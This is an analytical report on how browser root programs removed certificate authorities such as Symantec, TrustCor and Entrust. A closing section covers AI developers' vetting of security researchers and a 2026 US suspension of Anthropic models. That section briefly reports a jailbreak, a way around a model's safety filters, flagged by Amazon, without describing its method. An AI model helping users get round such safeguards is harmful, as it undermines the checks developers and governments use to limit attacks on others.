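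Chrome 66 and Firefox 60 rejected the older certificates in spring 2018. Google introduced the final block gradually in Chrome 70 and made it the default in Chrome 71, according to Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*. Mozilla postponed its final step from Firefox 63, due in October, to Firefox 64. By Mozilla's count that month, well over 1% of the million most popular websites still used certificates that Firefox would then reject, although their owners had had more than a year's notice.

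Both browsers made exceptions for intermediates that other companies ran independently under Symantec's roots. Google and Apple each had one. Symantec said both companies fully controlled their intermediates and had them audited, so the exceptions were reasonable. But Google was exempting its own certificates from a penalty it had largely designed.

### How much protection did size give?

In its first proposal, Google cited Symantec's large share of all certificates and the risk of breaking too many sites as reasons to move slowly. A participant on Mozilla's mailing list accused Symantec of relying on being "too big to fail".

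Size does not explain all of the difference from DigiNotar, because the DigiNotar case was more urgent. Attackers were already using a false DigiNotar certificate, and nobody could tell how many others existed. WoSign is a better comparison for Symantec, since browser makers removed both without such an emergency. WoSign's existing customers had months to leave, but Chrome refused its new certificates from the start. Symantec could keep selling certificates throughout the negotiations, and customers who bought them before December 2017 could use them in Chrome until October 2018. Symantec also had a business worth selling at the end, while DigiNotar went bankrupt.

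The negotiations delayed Symantec's removal but made it more complete. The March proposal would have allowed Symantec to keep issuing short-lived certificates from its own system, but under the final plan Chrome rejected every certificate from that system.

No root program has had to deal with a break-in like DigiNotar's at a CA as large as Symantec. Blocking the CA at once would cut people off from a large share of the web, while waiting would leave them open to interception. Shorter certificate lifetimes will make the choice somewhat easier. In 2017 a certificate could last 39 months, so refusing only new ones would have left old ones in use for years. Under the 47-day limit due in 2029, the last old certificate would expire within seven weeks of a browser refusing new ones. Site owners would still have to find another CA in that time, and the few other large CAs might struggle to take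 them all on.

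## Removing an authority for its ownership or its compliance record

Root programs have also removed CAs without proof of an attack on users. They removed WoSign and TrustCor mainly over who owned them and what the two companies had said about their ownership. They removed Camerfirma, Entrust, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock for repeatedly breaking rules and handling the consequences badly.

### WoSign conceals a purchase

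In 2015 WoSign, a Chinese CA, bought StartCom, an Israeli one. Mozilla allowed such purchases but required CAs to disclose them, and WoSign did not disclose this one. Mozilla also found that WoSign had backdated certificates. CAs had to stop issuing certificates that used SHA-1, an aging hash function, by January 1, 2016, but WoSign kept issuing some and dated them December 2015.

Mozilla announced its decision on October 24, 2016, and said that both companies had denied the purchase and the backdating until the evidence was conclusive. Firefox would reject their certificates dated after October 21. This cutoff relied on dates set by a company that had already falsified some, so Mozilla warned that it would remove the roots at once if it found more backdating. StartCom closed in 2018.

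### What researchers found out about TrustCor

TrustCor was a small certificate authority registered in Panama. Joel Reardon, a professor at the University of Calgary, came across it while studying a software kit that secretly gathered data from Android phones. The kit came from Measurement Systems, another Panamanian company. On November 8, 2022, Reardon told Mozilla's mailing list in *concerns about Trustcor* (2022) that the two companies had registered a month apart with identical officers. The Washington Post reported the same day that TrustCor's address was a mail drop at a UPS store in Toronto and that one of its listed leaders had died months earlier, according to IT Brew's *Mozilla, Microsoft ditch root certificate authority under cloud of suspicion* (2022).

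The claims against TrustCor rested on evidence of very different strength.

| Claim | Evidence | TrustCor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| It had shared officers with Measurement Systems | Company records, and a document TrustCor gave Mozilla | Denied at first, then explained by shared investors |
| Its email app, MsgSafe, had contained the data-gathering kit | A copy of a test version, which researchers took apart | Admitted, and blamed on a contractor |
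| It had ties to Packet Forensics, an American surveillance contractor | Old domain registrations, and a name on the filings of a similarly named company | Denied |
| It had issued false certificates | None | Denied |

Reardon qualified the third claim, writing that the name on the filings might belong to a different person. He also wrote that he had no evidence that TrustCor had been anything but a competent CA. Serge Egelman, Reardon's collaborator at the University of California, Berkeley, went further and suggested that somebody might have copied TrustCor's private keys when the company was founded, but nobody produced evidence for this.

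### TrustCor's defense

Rachel McPherson, who ran TrustCor's CA, answered the researchers and the root programs at length. She said that the shared investors had been passive, with one exception, that an agreement barred shareholders from controlling the CA, and that ownership had begun passing to employees in 2021. According to her, the contractor had put the kit into a test version of MsgSafe available to fewer than one in a thousand of its users, and TrustCor had abandoned the app years before. She also argued that governments and defense companies owned other CAs in the root stores, but declined to name any.

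Some of this was reasonable, and TrustCor had supporters. Dimitris Zacharopoulos of the Greek CA HARICA had worked with its staff on the CA/Browser Forum's network security rules and thought they were competent. TrustCor had also dealt properly with its four earlier incidents. But McPherson first wrote that "for certain" TrustCor and the other companies had no officers in common, then acknowledged ten days later that they shared a group of investors. MsgSafe stated on its home page that it could not read its users' email. Filippo Valsorda opened an account, reset the password and could still read an old message, so the service must have been able to decrypt it.

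Kathleen Wilson announced Mozilla's decision on November 30. Mozilla said it had no evidence of mis-issuance and based the decision on facts that TrustCor had not disputed, including the shared officers and the kit in MsgSafe. Its reasons did not include Packet Forensics, which had made the story newsworthy. Mozilla held that a CA must not be closely tied to a company that distributed malware. McPherson's answer that MsgSafe was a separate business carried little weight, because McPherson managed both and TrustCor had told Mozilla that MsgSafe was a main benefit of keeping it in the program.

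Firefox rejected TrustCor's new certificates from the day of the announcement and kept accepting the old ones until they expired. Google was stricter, announcing in December that Chrome would block all of TrustCor's certificates from about March 7, 2023. Few sites were likely to be affected. Google had found that only about 35% of the names in TrustCor's certificates were publicly reachable, and that most of the certificates covered addresses from a single provider of free domain names.

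### How a CA reports its own errors

In the other cases, the evidence came mostly from reports the CAs wrote about themselves. When a CA discovers that it has mis-issued a certificate, it must revoke the certificate within 24 hours or five days, depending on the fault, and post a first report on Bugzilla, normally within 72 hours. A full report follows, with a timeline, the underlying causes, and dated corrective actions. Anyone can ask questions on the ticket, and the CA must answer them.

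A CA that misses the revocation deadline must open a second ticket to explain why. Mozilla expects the explanation to cover each customer separately and to show that the circumstances were exceptional. It does not accept the argument that a faulty certificate is harmless.

Such reports are routine. Wilson (2024), in *Mozilla News*, counted 136 incidents across all CAs that were open at some point between January 1 and May 20, 2024. Of these, 25 involved late revocation. Most incidents are closed without the CA being removed, as one was in 2026 after an outsider told DigiCert that a certificate named the wrong country.

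Root programs often care more about a CA's incident report than about the original error. They cannot inspect the CA's systems, so they use its explanation to judge whether it understands what went wrong and would notice the next fault. Having to revoke certificates over a trivial fault also tests whether the CA could handle an emergency. If it cannot replace 20,000 certificates in five days, it probably could not replace them if someone stole their keys.

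### Entrust and the missing link

Entrust, a North American company, was one of the oldest CAs and ranked among the top twenty by number of valid certificates, according to Hardman's *Where Trust Bottoms Out*. In March 2024, Ryan Dickson of Google's root program pointed out that Entrust's extended-validation certificates lacked a required link to the company's certification practice statement (CPS). The fault affected about 26,668 certificates but would not have helped an attacker.

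Entrust decided to keep issuing certificates with the fault and not to revoke those it had already issued. It argued that the rules were ambiguous and that replacing the certificates would hurt customers without improving security. It also proposed that the CA/Browser Forum drop the requirement. After an outcry on Bugzilla, Entrust reversed both decisions, but by May 1, long after the five-day deadline, it had revoked only 55% of the certificates.

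Closer scrutiny of Entrust revealed further problems. Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024) lists 15 incidents from March to May. Eight began with an error in a certificate, a document or a technical service. The other seven were late reports, late answers, and late or refused revocations. In one, a support employee did not recognize a message as a report of a faulty certificate. In another, Entrust issued 1,176 certificates marked for identifying clients but not servers, and after more than a month it had revoked 26% of them.

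Entrust had its best case in an incident caused by an error in its own certification practice statement (CPS). For four days in March, a passage in the CPS was in the wrong place, so 6,008 certificates that met the common rules did not match the CPS. Entrust corrected the document but refused to revoke the certificates, because the replacements would have been the same apart from their dates. That was sensible in practical terms, but critics objected that the rules require revocation anyway and that Entrust had again decided for itself which rule to follow.

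### Promises from 2020

Mozilla had seen similar conduct from Entrust in 2020, when the company used the wrong hash function in some certificates and at first chose to let them expire instead of revoking them. After criticism from Ryan Sleevi, then an adviser to Mozilla's program, Entrust revoked them and made seven promises, including never again to decide against revocation, to plan to revoke on time, and to recommend automatic renewal to its customers.

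In May 2024 Mozilla asked Entrust to explain by June 7 why so little had changed. Mozilla's Ben Wilson wrote that the errors "were relatively minor initially" but that the company's response had made them much worse. Mozilla wanted a plan with deadlines and with targets that outsiders could measure.

Entrust delivered its report on the last day. One commenter found that it repeated several of Entrust's 2020 promises in nearly the same words. Entrust now planned to teach customers about revocation deadlines by the end of July 2024, though it had promised four years earlier to notify them. It listed setting up a "cross-functional change control board" as a completed action but did not explain what the board would decide. Another commenter, Watson Ladd, objected that Entrust appeared to charge customers extra for the automation it had promised to encourage.

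Entrust said the delays occurred because the few employees who could investigate a fault and order a revocation also answered customers, replied to critics and wrote the reports, so each new ticket slowed work on the others. This explanation is believable, but it also means that Entrust had too few people for a serious emergency, and the commenter found nothing in the plan about hiring more.

Not everyone thought removal was justified. A commenter on Bugzilla had urged a "balanced approach" that spring and credited Entrust with trying to comply. The newsletter article *Mozilla Entrust Issues* accused Entrust of gross negligence, but argued that its record was not as bad as those of previously removed CAs and that root programs could impose milder penalties.

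### Removal and sale

Google acted first, on June 27, while Mozilla was still studying the report. It cited six years of compliance failures, unmet commitments and a lack of measurable progress, and said it had lost confidence in Entrust's "competence, reliability, and integrity". Chrome would reject certificates first logged after October 31, which Google later moved to November 11. Todd Wilkinson, Entrust's chief executive, assured customers that the events had "no security implications", according to Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*. Wilkinson did not address Google's reasons, since Google had not accused Entrust of exposing anyone to an attack.

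Mozilla followed on July 31. Wilson (2024) wrote in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS* that Entrust's new commitments were "not meaningfully different" from the ones it had broken, and set a cutoff of November 30. Apple chose November 15. A customer who bought a certificate from Entrust in the last week of November could use it in Firefox but not in Chrome or Safari. Mike Shaver, a participant on Mozilla's list, had asked Wilson to use Google's date to avoid this mismatch.

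Entrust stayed in the market by giving up the part of the work it had done badly. It arranged to check the identity of organizations for SSL.com, which would verify control of domains, issue the certificates, revoke them when necessary and take responsibility for any errors. Mozilla supported this arrangement. In early 2025 the CA Sectigo bought Entrust's public certificate business. By then Entrust was reselling certificates from both Sectigo and SSL.com, and it kept responsibility for its old roots, according to the mailing-list discussion *Sectigo acquires Entrust business* (2025).

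The roots still mattered because customers were using certificates issued before the cutoffs. Zacharopoulos pointed out in the same discussion that some software cannot apply a cutoff by date. Its makers must either keep trusting a root completely or drop it, and dropping it breaks sites that Chrome and Firefox meant to spare. SSLMate's *Entrust Distrust More Disruptive Than Intended* argues that browser makers should have based the cutoff on when Entrust's certificates expire instead of when they were issued.

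### Camerfirma, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock

Camerfirma, a Spanish CA, was an earlier case of the same kind. In December 2020 and January 2021, Mozilla reviewed its record, which came to include 26 incidents going back to 2017. Two dated from January, after Camerfirma knew it was under review. Mozilla (2021) concluded that distrusting Camerfirma was in its users' best interests. It stopped accepting website certificates from two of Camerfirma's roots and phased out older roots it trusted only for email.

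On May 30, 2025, Google announced that Chrome would drop Chunghwa Telecom, a Taiwanese telecommunications company, and Netlock, a Hungarian CA. Google cited compliance failures, unmet commitments and a lack of measurable progress, in almost the same words it had used for Entrust. In the announcement, it did not say how many incidents there had been or which commitments had been broken, and it did not distinguish between the two companies. Readers could search Bugzilla for each company's tickets but could not tell which ones had led to the decision.

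Chrome would reject certificates first logged after July 31. Both CAs had to keep following Chrome's rules until their roots left the store. Chrome Root Program (2025) warned in *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* that it might otherwise remove the roots sooner or restrict them to certain domains. In September, GlobalSign told Mozilla's mailing list that it intended to provide reselling services to Chunghwa Telecom, which gave Chunghwa a way to keep serving its customers, as Entrust had done.

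### DigiCert's break-in of 2026

DigiCert's incident in the spring of 2026 did more harm than anything Entrust had reported. Security Now!'s *DigiCert does it right* (2026) reproduces much of the company's own account. The intruder got in through customer support:

1. On April 2 someone contacted DigiCert's support chat and sent a file disguised as a screenshot. Security software blocked four attempts, but a fifth infected an employee's computer. DigiCert cleaned it the next day and concluded that it had contained the attack.
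2. On April 4 the same trick infected a second employee's computer, which had no such software.
3. From there the intruder opened a support tool that let staff see customers' accounts. It displayed codes for certificates that DigiCert had approved but not yet delivered.
4. With those codes the intruder collected the certificates. They were for signing software, so Windows would treat a program signed with one as coming from a known company.

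Criminals used some of the certificates to sign malware. DigiCert found the second infection on April 14, after outside researchers had reported suspicious certificates. DigiCert revoked 60 certificates, each within 24 hours of identifying it. It had tied 27 to the intruder and revoked the other 33 because it could not confirm that the customers controlled them.

In the report, DigiCert acknowledged its own part in the incident. After the first infection, staff had not checked the other computers exposed to the same attack. The company had never treated the codes as secrets, though anyone holding one could collect a certificate. It could not explain why the second computer lacked protection, because its records went back only three years. It also said it had been lucky that one researcher persisted, since the intrusion might otherwise have gone unnoticed for longer. It listed 21 corrective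 actions.

DigiCert kept its place in the root stores. Its case is only partly comparable with Entrust's because it involved software-signing certificates, which are outside Chrome's root program. It also concerned a single incident, while Google and Mozilla had judged Entrust on years of incidents.

### Does candor pay?

The cases give limited support to the idea that a CA is safer reporting less, even though reporting every small fault builds a long public record against it. Entrust had to file nearly half of its tickets that spring only because it had been late or had refused to act. Root programs also removed Camerfirma and Entrust only after long exchanges in which the companies had chances to improve.

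Critics could show that Entrust had broken its word because it had made seven specific promises in public. Another CA might learn from this to promise only what nobody can check. Mozilla's demand for measurable targets was a sensible response, since it made vague promises a fault as well as broken ones.

DigiCert has not always welcomed scrutiny. In 2024 it discovered that it had skipped part of a domain check for more than 83,000 certificates. Rowley, who reported the fault for DigiCert, did not expect the company to miss the revocation deadline, but it later gave some customers extra days. In *DigiCert*, Brian Holland, who was Sectigo's general counsel, then disclosed that DigiCert's lawyers had written to Sectigo demanding that its compliance chief stop making certain statements on the ticket. Public review depends partly on competitors, who have the expertise to question a report and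 a commercial motive for doing so.

### Are similar records treated alike?

No root program publishes a threshold number of incidents for removal. A fixed number would be a poor rule, because a CA that issues millions of certificates will have more incidents than one that issues hundreds, and a limit would give CAs a reason not to report incidents. But without some stated measure, an outsider can hardly tell whether Netlock's record was worse than the record of a CA that stayed. Mozilla's treatment of Entrust is easier to defend than Google's treatment of Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, because Mozilla published the incidents, Entrust's earlier promises and its own objections to Entrust's plan.

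Ownership cases are harder to compare. Matthew Hardeman, who had defended DarkMatter in 2019, said in the TrustCor discussion that large investment funds probably own parts of several CAs and of some unsavory companies. He proposed that executives of each CA personally vouch for who controls it and be barred from the industry if they mislead a root program. That rule would have applied to WoSign's concealment, but it would have been less useful against TrustCor, whose managers said they had not known about the shared investors.

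### How much notice a member gets

Notice matters most to a CA's customers, who have to find a replacement and may already have paid for a certificate that browsers will reject.

| CA | Program | Announcement | Last date for accepted certificates | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WoSign and StartCom | Mozilla | October 24, 2016 | October 21, 2016 | None |
| TrustCor | Mozilla | November 30, 2022 | November 30, 2022 | None |
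| Entrust | Google | June 27, 2024 | November 11, 2024 | 137 days |
| Entrust | Mozilla | July 31, 2024 | November 30, 2024 | 122 days |
| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock | Google | May 30, 2025 | July 31, 2025 | 62 days |

The three CAs removed without notice were those whose honesty or connections were in question, though Mozilla had warned TrustCor on November 8 that a cutoff might come on November 29. A browser maker that doubts a CA's honesty has good reason not to let it issue certificates for another four months. Google's announcements do not explain why Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock got less than half as much notice as Entrust. Entrust probably had more customers to move, but smaller CAs' customers also need time.

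Microsoft gave TrustCor the worst terms, setting its cutoff at November 1, 2022, a week before the public discussion began. McPherson said Microsoft had sent no warning, and that more than 1,200 customers had bought certificates in November that Microsoft's software would now reject.

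## Holding the root programs themselves to account

Microsoft could reject TrustCor's newest certificates without warning because a root program rarely needs anyone else's approval. No regulator decides when a browser maker may remove a CA, apart from the European Union's rules on qualified certificates. Weaker checks restrain the programs, but most of them help users more than they help a CA that thinks a program has treated it unfairly.

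### Public reasons and appeals

Mozilla explains its decisions more fully than Google, Apple or Microsoft. A certificate authority can also appeal to the committee that heard DarkMatter's case, but the committee is Mozilla's own and overturns only clear errors. The other three companies' published procedures do not appear to offer even this limited appeal.

In April 2025 Mozilla invited criticism of its own program at a 90-minute roundtable (Mozilla, 2025). The topics included how efficiently it admits CAs and how clearly it communicates. One participant objected to the format, arguing that a written discussion would include more people and leave a record.

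Journalists and other outsiders sometimes supply details that a root program leaves out. Google gave no figures when it announced the removal of Chunghwa Telecom, but The Stack's *Untrusted* reported that Chunghwa had mis-issued 12,911 certificates in 2024 and resisted requests to revoke them. This makes the removal easier to understand, although Google had not said how much those certificates influenced its decision.

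Public criticism also depends on people being willing to speak. When DigiCert's lawyers wrote to Sectigo about its compliance chief, Holland warned that a critic with less money might "stop asking uncomfortable questions".

### Four programs of unequal weight

A CA removed from one root store can stay in the other three, but this helps little if the store that removed it is Chrome's. Hurst's *WebPKI Market Analysis* puts Chrome at about 67% of browser use and Firefox at under 3%. Few site owners would buy a certificate that fails for two thirds of their visitors. Mozilla's influence extends well beyond Firefox because so much other software copies its list.

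Users can restrain a browser maker by leaving. Grindal and colleagues point out that people may switch if their browser blocks sites that work elsewhere, which discourages hasty removals. They add that browser makers lose fewer users if they all adopt the same standard. Acting together helped in Kazakhstan, where no popular browser was left that accepted the state's root. But if browser makers together removed a CA by mistake, it would have almost no market left.

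Since Chrome 127, employers have been able to override Chrome's removal of a CA on their own machines by installing the CA's root locally, which lets them keep using its certificates. A hospital whose scheduling system still depends on Chunghwa Telecom could do this on staff computers, but an online shop could not do it on its customers' phones. The option gives a removed CA's customers more time to replace internal systems, but it does not restore the CA's public business.

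### Contracts, courts and competition law

There is no well-known case of a removed CA suing a browser maker, though a dispute could have ended privately. Removed CAs had practical reasons not to sue. Recent removals gave at most a few months' notice, and a lawsuit would probably have taken longer. Symantec and Entrust also needed the browser makers' cooperation while they moved customers to other CAs. A CA suing Microsoft could cite a contract, but Microsoft's rules give the company so much discretion that a breach would be hard to prove.

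The nearest court case was brought by a CA's customer against the CA. In July 2024, DigiCert had to revoke certificates because of a faulty domain check. Alegeus Technologies, a health-industry company, sued and won a temporary order preventing DigiCert from revoking Alegeus's certificates, according to *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024).

The Baseline Requirements require CAs' contracts with customers to reserve the CA's right to revoke certificates. At a CA/Browser Forum meeting in March 2025, a Cisco representative pointed out that a talk on the case had focused on American law, while many CAs operate elsewhere. The speaker answered that these contract terms should defeat such an order in most jurisdictions. The speaker thought nobody had shown the terms to the court, and guessed that the lawyers had not known about them.

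An order like this binds the CA but not the browser makers. Google could still block the certificates itself, or count the missed deadline against DigiCert. A CA could therefore have to either disobey a judge or break the rules that keep it in the root stores.

Competition law has had more effect on how the companies behave in meetings. Under the CA/Browser Forum bylaws, each face-to-face meeting opens with the reading of a statement that bars discussion of prices, costs, planned services and the division of customers. Members also may not use the Forum to hold back one another's products. Each browser maker removes CAs in its own name rather than through the Forum, which makes it harder for a CA to argue that its competitors conspired against it.

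A CA would probably have a better antitrust argument against a browser maker that also issued certificates. DigitalTrust's complaint did not test this, because Mozilla has no CA.

### Google and Microsoft judge their own competitors

Google and Microsoft each run both a CA and a root program. Hurst compared CAs, probably in 2025, by their share of the certificates in the public logs and by how often Firefox relied on them.

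| CA | Share of certificates | Rank by Firefox use | Owner runs a root program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let's Encrypt | 46.1% | Third | No |
| Google Trust Services | Between 10.5% and 28.6% | First | Yes |
| GoDaddy | 10.5% | Lower | No |
| DigiCert | 8.3% | Second | No |
| Microsoft | 6.5% | Did not register | Yes |

Hurst ranked Google second by number of certificates but didn't give its share. That share must lie between GoDaddy's 10.5% and the 28.6% left after subtracting the other four CAs' shares. Google ranks higher by use because its certificates protect YouTube, Gmail and the sites of cloud customers such as Wix, while many of GoDaddy's protect parked domains that hardly anyone visits.

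Grindal and colleagues measured the market differently. They took a random sample of a million web addresses in January 2023, obtained certificates from 487,476 of them, and traced 61% of those certificates to Let's Encrypt. The two methods differ too much to show whether Let's Encrypt's share has fallen since.

The same paper states that browser makers "do not participate in the CA market" and so gain nothing from excluding a CA unfairly. This is wrong about Google and Microsoft, and the paper mentions Google's CA as a supplier to Cloudflare. Google can benefit from its CA without charging for certificates, because it includes them with its cloud hosting. Mozilla has no such interest, and Apple does not appear among the large issuers.

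### Was Microsoft's CA treated more gently?

The best test of favoritism so far began with a typing error in July 2024, when Microsoft's CA published a certification practice statement (CPS) that said its certificates lacked a setting they had always included. Nothing was wrong with the certificates themselves, but the rules require a CA to revoke within five days any certificate that contradicts its CPS. By the time an outside researcher reported a mismatch in April 2025, the error affected 100.3 million certificates, of which about 75.4 million were still valid, according to Mozilla Bugzilla's *Microsoft PKI Services*.

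Microsoft missed the deadline. It explained that revoking all the certificates at once would produce revocation lists of more than 600 megabytes. Software that downloads such a list to check a certificate might time out and then reject good certificates too. Microsoft planned to revoke in weekly batches until November 15, 2025, 204 days after the report, and expected many of the certificates to expire first. More than 90% of the certificates that were still valid were no longer in use.

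A commenter asked whether Microsoft expected to remain trusted, since Entrust's removal had begun with a similar event. Entrust had also refused to revoke 6,008 certificates over an error in its certification practice statement. Another commenter compared the demand for revocation to recalling washing machines because of a typo in the manual. Google's root program, which had understood that Microsoft's CA was highly automated, pressed Microsoft on what part that automation was playing in the response.

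Microsoft had more time than the rules allow, and the number of certificates seems to explain this better than its ownership of a root program does, since revoking 75 million could have harmed users in a way that revoking 6,008 could not. DigiCert owns no root program, yet after its faulty domain check it dropped its plan to revoke within 24 hours once it had talked to the root programs, as Rowley reported. It took up to 120 hours, according to BTW Media's *DigiCert's revocation deadline turned certificate validation into an uptime accountability test*. Entrust's removal doesn't show that Microsoft benefited from ownership either, because it followed years of broken promises.

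Microsoft revoked certificates quickly when doing so was easy. In July 2025 it found 784 certificates that lacked a field required by its certification practice statement and revoked them the next day, according to Mozilla Bugzilla's *Microsoft PKI Services* (2025).

The clearest sign of self-interest comes from an older case, when Google exempted its own intermediate while removing Symantec, although Apple got the same exemption. These cases are too few to settle whether the vendors' own CAs get easier treatment. That would require comparing how the programs respond to similar faults at many CAs. Having separate programs provides some protection, because Google can publicly question Microsoft's CA and Mozilla can question both companies' CAs.

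### Private cooperation or uneven effort?

Grindal and colleagues give the most favorable assessment of the arrangement. They treat reliable authentication as a public good: one person's use leaves no less for others, and nobody is shut out. Browser makers could have kept their lists secret to gain an advantage, but they publish them and share rules because one bad CA endangers every site and every browser. Grindal and colleagues think governments could not easily have done this job, because their authority stops at their borders and many of them spy on web traffic.

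Voting data from the CA/Browser Forum support the claim that certificate authorities (CAs) and browser makers can cooperate. Of 192 ballots, 156 passed, most of them almost unanimously. The two groups took opposite sides on only 15 ballots, and in 11 of those the CAs were in favor and the browser makers against.

These figures probably make the system look more harmonious than it is. Members can drop a proposal before the vote if it seems likely to fail. The count also leaves out rules that browser makers imposed on their own, including Apple's one-year limit on certificates. Website owners and users have no vote, so they cannot register dissent. The ten people the team interviewed were among the Forum's most active participants, so they were unlikely to include its harshest critics.

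In *Safeguarding Internet Trust* (2024), Ryan Hurst argues that browser makers treat root programs as a cost of doing business, and that the programs compete with commercial projects for staff and attention. Hurst considers enforcement inconsistent and says the programs keep CAs that issue only dozens or hundreds of certificates a year but could impersonate any site. One example is ICP-Brasil, which announced that it would stop issuing website certificates but was still issuing them months later. Hurst also contrasts DarkMatter's exclusion with the continued trust in other CAs tied to governments.

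Hurst has run Microsoft's program, worked at Google and helped at least seven of the ten largest CAs gain admission, but the evidence for uneven effort is still mostly examples. When Amazon's CA wrote in its CPS that it might backdate revocation lists by "up to a few hours", Apple, Mozilla and Google each objected in public that nobody could audit such a vague limit. Hurst mentions no reply from Microsoft. But Grindal and colleagues' count of attendance ranks Microsoft as the fourth most active participant in the Forum in 2022, just behind Apple. So Microsoft was taking part in making the rules, though that is different from checking whether CAs follow them.

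Better supervision alone would not stop attackers from tricking an honest CA that follows its procedures. At a workshop that Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy held for browser makers, CAs and others, two researchers demonstrated this by obtaining a certificate for a US government website in front of the participants. They used a network attack, which diverts internet traffic so that the CA's check of the domain reaches the attacker's machine.

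CAs can reduce the risk by checking each domain from several places on the internet, since an attacker is less likely to divert all the routes. But the extra checks cost money, bring in no revenue and may drive customers to a CA with fewer of them. An attacker can also choose a CA that doesn't do them. CITP concluded that every CA has to adopt such defenses, and the workshop led participants to start drafting a Forum ballot to require these checks. The need for every CA to take part is a good argument for common rules, but it doesn't justify leaving their enforcement to four companies.

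### Has mis-issuance fallen?

The best long-term figures come from a 2018 study by Deepak Kumar and colleagues, which Grindal and colleagues cite. More than 12% of the certificates issued in 2012 contained errors or broke a standard or recommendation, compared with 0.02% in 2017.

Part of the fall came from a change in who issued certificates. Let's Encrypt, Comodo and cPanel had signed 80% of the certificates in the study and made almost no errors. That change cannot explain the whole fall, because if the CAs that signed the other 20% had still made errors at the 2012 rate, the overall rate would have been about 2.4% rather than 0.02%. Their combined rate was at most 0.1%, so either these CAs had improved greatly or the worst had left the market.

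Root programs can claim some credit for the fall. The Baseline Requirements took effect in July 2012, and CAs followed them because browser makers could otherwise remove them. But automation was spreading during the same years, and the study has no comparison group of CAs that were not subject to the rules. The fall also came too early to be a result of Chrome's universal logging requirement in 2018, Google's own root store in 2022, or the removals of TrustCor and Entrust.

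The figures also provide little information about the most dangerous certificates. Most of the errors in such a count are errors of form that software can find by reading the certificate. A well-formed certificate issued to the wrong person would pass that check. In March 2026, Dimitris Zacharopoulos of HARICA asked Mozilla to define more concretely which revocations involve a security problem and which are administrative, according to the CA/Browser Forum minutes. Ben Wilson agreed that this would help.

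Incident reports are no better as a measure of progress. Hurst reviewed about 500 from 2018 onward and classed about 70% as process failures, such as late audits and incomplete reports, rather than software faults. A rise in reports could mean that CAs had become worse, or that root programs had started requiring reports of smaller mistakes. Hurst also calculates that browser makers have had to drop a major CA every 1.23 years on average, which could mean that root programs keep admitting unreliable CAs or that they have become better at catching them.

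## How AI developers vet cyber defenders

An AI model that can find a weakness in a bank's software is as useful to a thief as to the bank's engineers. Both might ask it to read the same code and prove that an attack would work, so the model's developer often cannot tell from the request who is asking. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have responded by making their public models refuse much security work and requiring people who need more help to show who they are and what they do.

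*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on Anthropic's public models "block most cyber work". Classifiers, automatic filters that run alongside the model, do much of the blocking. Vetted defenders get looser filters, stronger models or both.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so that they could secure software that many others depend on. The first members included Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The 150 organizations that joined in June included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. The Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity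 agency, also got access.

Anthropic did not yet have a formal program for deciding who could use Mythos. Organizations spent two months lobbying the company for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

With this access, Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Anthropic got this figure by surveying a limited number of partners and thinks the true impact was at least five times higher. But a vulnerability remains dangerous until somebody fixes it, and Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that the project had not yet reduced the risk of attacks enough.

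### The government shuts off access

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos models for the general public. Fable 5's filters sent risky security questions to an older model. Glasswing's members could upgrade to Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions. The US government stopped both three days later.

In a letter on June 12, the US government barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not exclude only foreign nationals at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone, and Glasswing's members lost access to Mythos 5.

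The order came after Amazon, a Glasswing partner, warned about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). The administration said Anthropic had not taken the warning seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported.

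Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was essentially a request for Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said this had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find. If that is accurate, the government was objecting to something defenders do every day. Outsiders could not check this account because the government had published neither the order nor its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted. Some observers wondered whether the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February.

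The order also rested on a new legal basis, treating access to a model over the internet as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that using software remotely was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that administers export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

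### The government reopens it

For a few days, the government decided which defenders could use Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model. On June 26, Lutnick cleared more than 100 US institutions to use it, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). An annex to his letter named them, and he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) notes that the public did not learn which organizations were on the list.

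OpenAI accepted a similar arrangement on the same day. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It described this as a short-term step.

Allies had no such route. Semafor reported that European officials were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington. It also reported that US officials had objected to one of Anthropic's partners, apparently a South Korean telecommunications company, because of its links to China.

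Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and report them, to tell the government about malicious use, and to work with it on future releases. The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026).

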